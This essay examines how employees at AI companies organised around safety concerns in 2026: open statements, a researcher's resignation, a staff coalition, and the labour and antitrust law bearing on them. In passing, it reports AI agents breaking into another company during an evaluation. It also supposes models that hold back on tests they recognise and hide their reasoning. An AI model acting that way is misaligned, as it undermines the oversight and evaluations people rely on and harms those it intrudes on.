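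The statement was also fairly safe to sign, at least at two of the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and their companies endorsed it, so employees there who signed were agreeing with their employers. The 1,134 signatures are therefore weaker evidence of dissent than the 13 on the 2024 letter, which criticised the companies. Even so, 267 people withheld their names.

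Signatories of the statement made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that thezvi reproduces. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, which listed 10,473 people at OpenAI. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025, so the LinkedIn figure may be too high, and the true share of OpenAI staff who signed may be larger. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed with the statement, been afraid to sign it or never seen it.

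### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the Coalition

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that he left because models were improving very quickly, nobody yet knew how to control them safely, and nobody knew whether researchers would solve that problem in time. The remarks NPR quotes mention no test result or internal document, so Anthropic would have had difficulty calling them a breach of confidentiality, but outsiders also had nothing specific to check.

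His colleagues recognised the argument. According to the New York Times article, one Anthropic employee wrote to others, "Jacob took the group chat public." Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed his posts, and many organised through office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. By then, employees joked about losing track of the many open letters and private group chats about AI safety.

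Several then spoke publicly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. All three, like Coxon, had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name, which put them on record as wanting a way to slow down. In September they gave their reasons much more bluntly.

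Two days after Coxon's posts, a former OpenAI employee, Pamela Mishkin, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal side project. It sought better safeguards and a way for employees to act together to make companies keep their safety promises. Mishkin addressed people who were considering quitting, and encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

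The New York Times did not name the Coalition's founders, give a membership figure or report any formal demands. Mishkin may be a founder or only the person who announced the group. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from later in the autumn, describes the group as helping employees who are interested in organising and investigating other ways to do more. The author vouches for the organising effort's leaders but doesn't name them either. Secrecy makes sense because an employer could use a membership list to decide whom to watch, but outsiders can't tell even roughly how many people the Coalition represents.

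### What employees use the networks for

The best-documented use of employee networks is to put pressure on executives. Six people told the New York Times that employees were urging their leaders to pause development until there were proper safeguards. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe another dispute, which followed OpenAI giving its staff a preview in June of a blog post on AI policy.

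Employees also use the networks to test their judgement. A researcher who thought she was the only one alarmed by the break-in could learn at a July gathering that people at two other companies felt the same. "It's what we've all been saying," an Anthropic employee wrote about Coxon's comments. This shows that colleagues agreed, but a useful test of judgement should sometimes lead someone to drop a worry, and no such case has become public.

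Friends at private dinners very likely helped each other decide whether to leave, though this is hard to document. Coxon called his own decision "mostly a gradual emotional thing", and Mishkin's announcement was clearly meant for people facing the same choice.

Comparing evidence across companies would matter most for evaluations, but whether employees do this can only be inferred. Suppose testers at two companies each notice that their newest model solves fewer hacking tasks when the prompt mentions a test. Each might blame a quirk of her own test environment. If they talked, they would have reason to suspect that the models were recognising tests and holding back, and that both companies' scores were too low. The New York Times article describes no such exchange, but people who had shared unpublished results with a competitor's staff would be unlikely to tell a reporter, so this is only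 weak evidence that it never happens.

A large group chat is a poor place for such an exchange because the risk of a leak grows with the number of members. Messages from the Anthropic chat ended up in a newspaper, so somebody in it must have passed them on or described them. If each of 50 members has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. For a dinner with six people, it is about 11%.

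### How much of the talk concerned evaluations

"Pacing the Frontier" contains no complaint about how companies test their models. Two of the personal comments published with it mention evaluation work. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, cited results from two similar benchmarks as evidence that models can find and exploit real software flaws. One was ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that even after three years of work on capability evaluations, he found the recent pace of progress "a shock". Both comments treat evaluations as good enough to show that AI is advancing fast.

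Some signatories probably doubt their employers' evaluations, though signing the statement doesn't show that they do. At least five of the 62 signatories from Meta had "evaluation" in their job titles. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, also signed by name, but nothing public connects her dismissal with the statement.

Governments could not agree to slow development at a certain level of capability unless evaluations could measure that level. If METR's estimates for one model can range from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counts cheating, companies could easily disagree about whether they had reached the agreed level. The signatories' request for "technical" tools could include better measurements, though they didn't specify any.

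Employees who want to stay anonymous may also keep their letters to general subjects, because specific details would help identify them. An entry such as "Anonymous — Meta" on the July list could be any of tens of thousands of people. An anonymous letter explaining that a biological test had too few questions could have come only from people who had seen the test.

### Why people speak once others have

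Suppose ten testers at a company all think an evaluation was too short. The first will sign a public letter even if nobody else has. The second will sign once it has one name, the third once it has two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first tester signs, which satisfies the second, and eventually all ten sign.

Now suppose the second tester has just taken out a mortgage and wants to see two names instead of one before signing. The first tester signs and everyone else waits. Outsiders see one disgruntled employee instead of a unanimous team, although all ten testers hold the same opinion as before. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this pattern in 1978, using the example of a riot.

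A dismissal can deter more people from signing than a mortgage can. If the original ten testers see a colleague lose her job and each then needs to see one more name than before, nobody signs. An organiser can get around this by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only if all ten sign, so each tester knows that her name will appear only with the nine others. Psst's Safe uses a similar idea when it holds a report until a colleague submits a matching one.

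John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing in July. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. For a view to be common knowledge, each person must hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Employees could see from a public list how many of their colleagues were worried, while a private survey could have shown this only to the organisers.

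The statements that followed Coxon's resignation fit the threshold model. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said that people had long been afraid of seeming alarmist and described "a bit of a dam break". But Hubinger posted on the same day as Coxon, and everyone who spoke out had the same recent news to react to, including fuller reports on the Hugging Face break-in, so they might have spoken that month even if Coxon had not resigned.

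### Verifying a signature without publishing a name

An anonymous letter has little credibility if anyone can sign it repeatedly. The organisers of the February letter verified that every signatory was a current employee of Google or OpenAI, but let signatories withhold their names from the public. The simplest way to do this is to have each person prove their employment to the organiser, for instance by replying from a work address, and then publish only the employer's name.

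The organiser then knows who the signatory is. A company could try to obtain the list of names through a lawsuit, and a message to a work address may leave a record on the company's own systems. In July, the organisers published one OpenAI employee's name as roon, the pseudonym he uses online. He said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred the pseudonym.

In the 1980s, cryptographers worked out how to check someone's identity without being able to connect it to her signature. The method, called a blind signature, works a little like an envelope lined with carbon paper. An employee writes a random number on a slip, seals it in the envelope and shows the organiser her staff badge. The organiser stamps the outside, which marks the slip without revealing the number. She later submits the stamped slip anonymously as her signature. The organiser can see that the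 stamp is genuine and that nobody has used the number before, but not whose envelope the slip came from. This works only if many people get stamps, because if three employees get them and three anonymous signatures appear, the organiser knows who signed.

### Agreement within one social circle

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that it was "striking" to see so many staff of different companies agree. A sceptic could reply that their views are not very independent, because they read the same blogs, move between the same few employers and now share group chats. Coxon worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, as did Daniel Ziegler, who signed both the 2024 letter and the July statement. If the same two dinner conversations alarmed twenty researchers, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those two conversations.

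This objection is fair, but it applies much more to some claims than others. A forecast that AI could kill everyone within ten years depends heavily on judgement, and friends influence one another's judgement. But a report that testers had four days with a model is no less reliable because the testers are friends. The signatories' comments also suggest less conformity than the objection implies, since some disagreed about whether pacing would help. NPR also notes that not all AI researchers share Coxon's concerns.

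It would help to know what researchers thought before they talked to each other. If testers at OpenAI and Anthropic had each written down that their company's models were hiding their reasoning, and only later learned that they agreed, their agreement would be strong evidence that the models were doing this.

### What labour law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together for "mutual aid or protection", even without a recognised union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate seven machinists fired for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. The Astral Codex Ten post suggests that two employees standing behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough for this protection. Employers may not spy on protected organising, but they can investigate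 leaks of confidential information.

The Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors, broadly those who use their own judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct others for the employer. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who set company policy. The July signatories include a head of safety, a research manager and an alignment team lead. Whether the law protects them depends on their actual authority, not their titles. Running an evaluation team gives a person the most knowledge of its shortcuts, but also makes them the team member most likely to be excluded.

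It is also doubtful whether public safety counts as a working condition. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, decided that section 7 did not protect them because they had called to help the residents, not to improve their own working conditions.

An evaluation team could run into the same problem. If three testers tell their manager that they need a second week of testing because they are working 20-hour days, section 7 should protect them. If they say they need it because the model might help someone build a weapon, section 7 may not protect them. They would be safer giving both reasons. Astral Codex Ten lists other safety demands that overlap with working conditions, including those about safety team staffing, whistleblower protection and the possible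 automation of researchers' jobs. The author doubts that employees could treat the end of the world as a matter of working conditions, since it would worsen everything else just as much.

Public criticism is riskier. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), technicians in a pay dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court held that the station could dismiss them for disloyalty. Testers who publicly attacked a system card without mentioning their own working conditions might similarly lose their protection.

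Astral Codex Ten argues that the law hardly matters, because top AI researchers are so scarce that companies would negotiate with a dozen who threatened to leave, and dismissing them would be a public-relations disaster. This may be true of a dozen famous researchers, but it is less reassuring for an ordinary tester. The risk of bad publicity did not stop OpenAI from dismissing three safety researchers that autumn, and the dismissals made national news.

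### Talking to a competitor's employees

Section 7 can protect employees of different companies who act together. An OpenAI tester and an Anthropic tester may compare their hours, the size of their teams and whether managers answer their complaints. But the Act does not give them a right to exchange trade secrets. If one of them shares an unpublished score or a method for eliciting a model's abilities, the other's employer could profit from it, which trade-secret law exists to prevent. The federal immunity for reports to officials and lawyers would not protect her. The two testers who suspected that their models were holding back would do better to report separately to the same regulator, which could compare the results without passing them to either company.

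Executives at the leading companies also fear that antitrust regulators would object if they agreed among themselves to slow down, two people told The New York Times. Astral Codex Ten proposes that employees make the agreement instead. For example, OpenAI's leaders might want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and argue that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. Organised employees at each company could promise to strike if their own employer built such a model, and OpenAI's leaders could then no longer use that argument.

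Unions have a broad exemption from antitrust law when they pursue their own members' interests. They can lose it by working with employers to restrict competition, as an electricians' union did in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945) when it joined manufacturers and contractors to keep other companies' goods out of New York City. The proposal would be at legal risk if executives had quietly encouraged it. Its author concedes that the example may be borderline legal, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model.

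### What the companies did afterwards

The week Coxon resigned, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff at a meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow improvements to their models' capabilities, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. That autumn, Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its systems, and OpenAI paused some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

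Employee pressure could explain the timing of these changes, but so could other factors. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and members of Congress from both parties were calling for investigations. Anthropic's leaders also held this position before Coxon resigned. The company had asked the leading developers in June to consider a coordinated pause, as The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported, and Amodei signed the July statement. Employees may have led executives to act sooner on a position they already held.

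In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin plausibly argues that staff could have more influence because companies fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. Others are wary of giving executives much credit for their change of tone. *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), from the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, states its advice in its title.

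The February letter is a better test of employees' power, because they wanted something their leaders did not. Nearly 900 people asked Google and OpenAI to hold out against the Pentagon, and Google DeepMind's British employees later voted to unionise, partly because of Google's negotiations with the Pentagon. Both companies nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use", according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.
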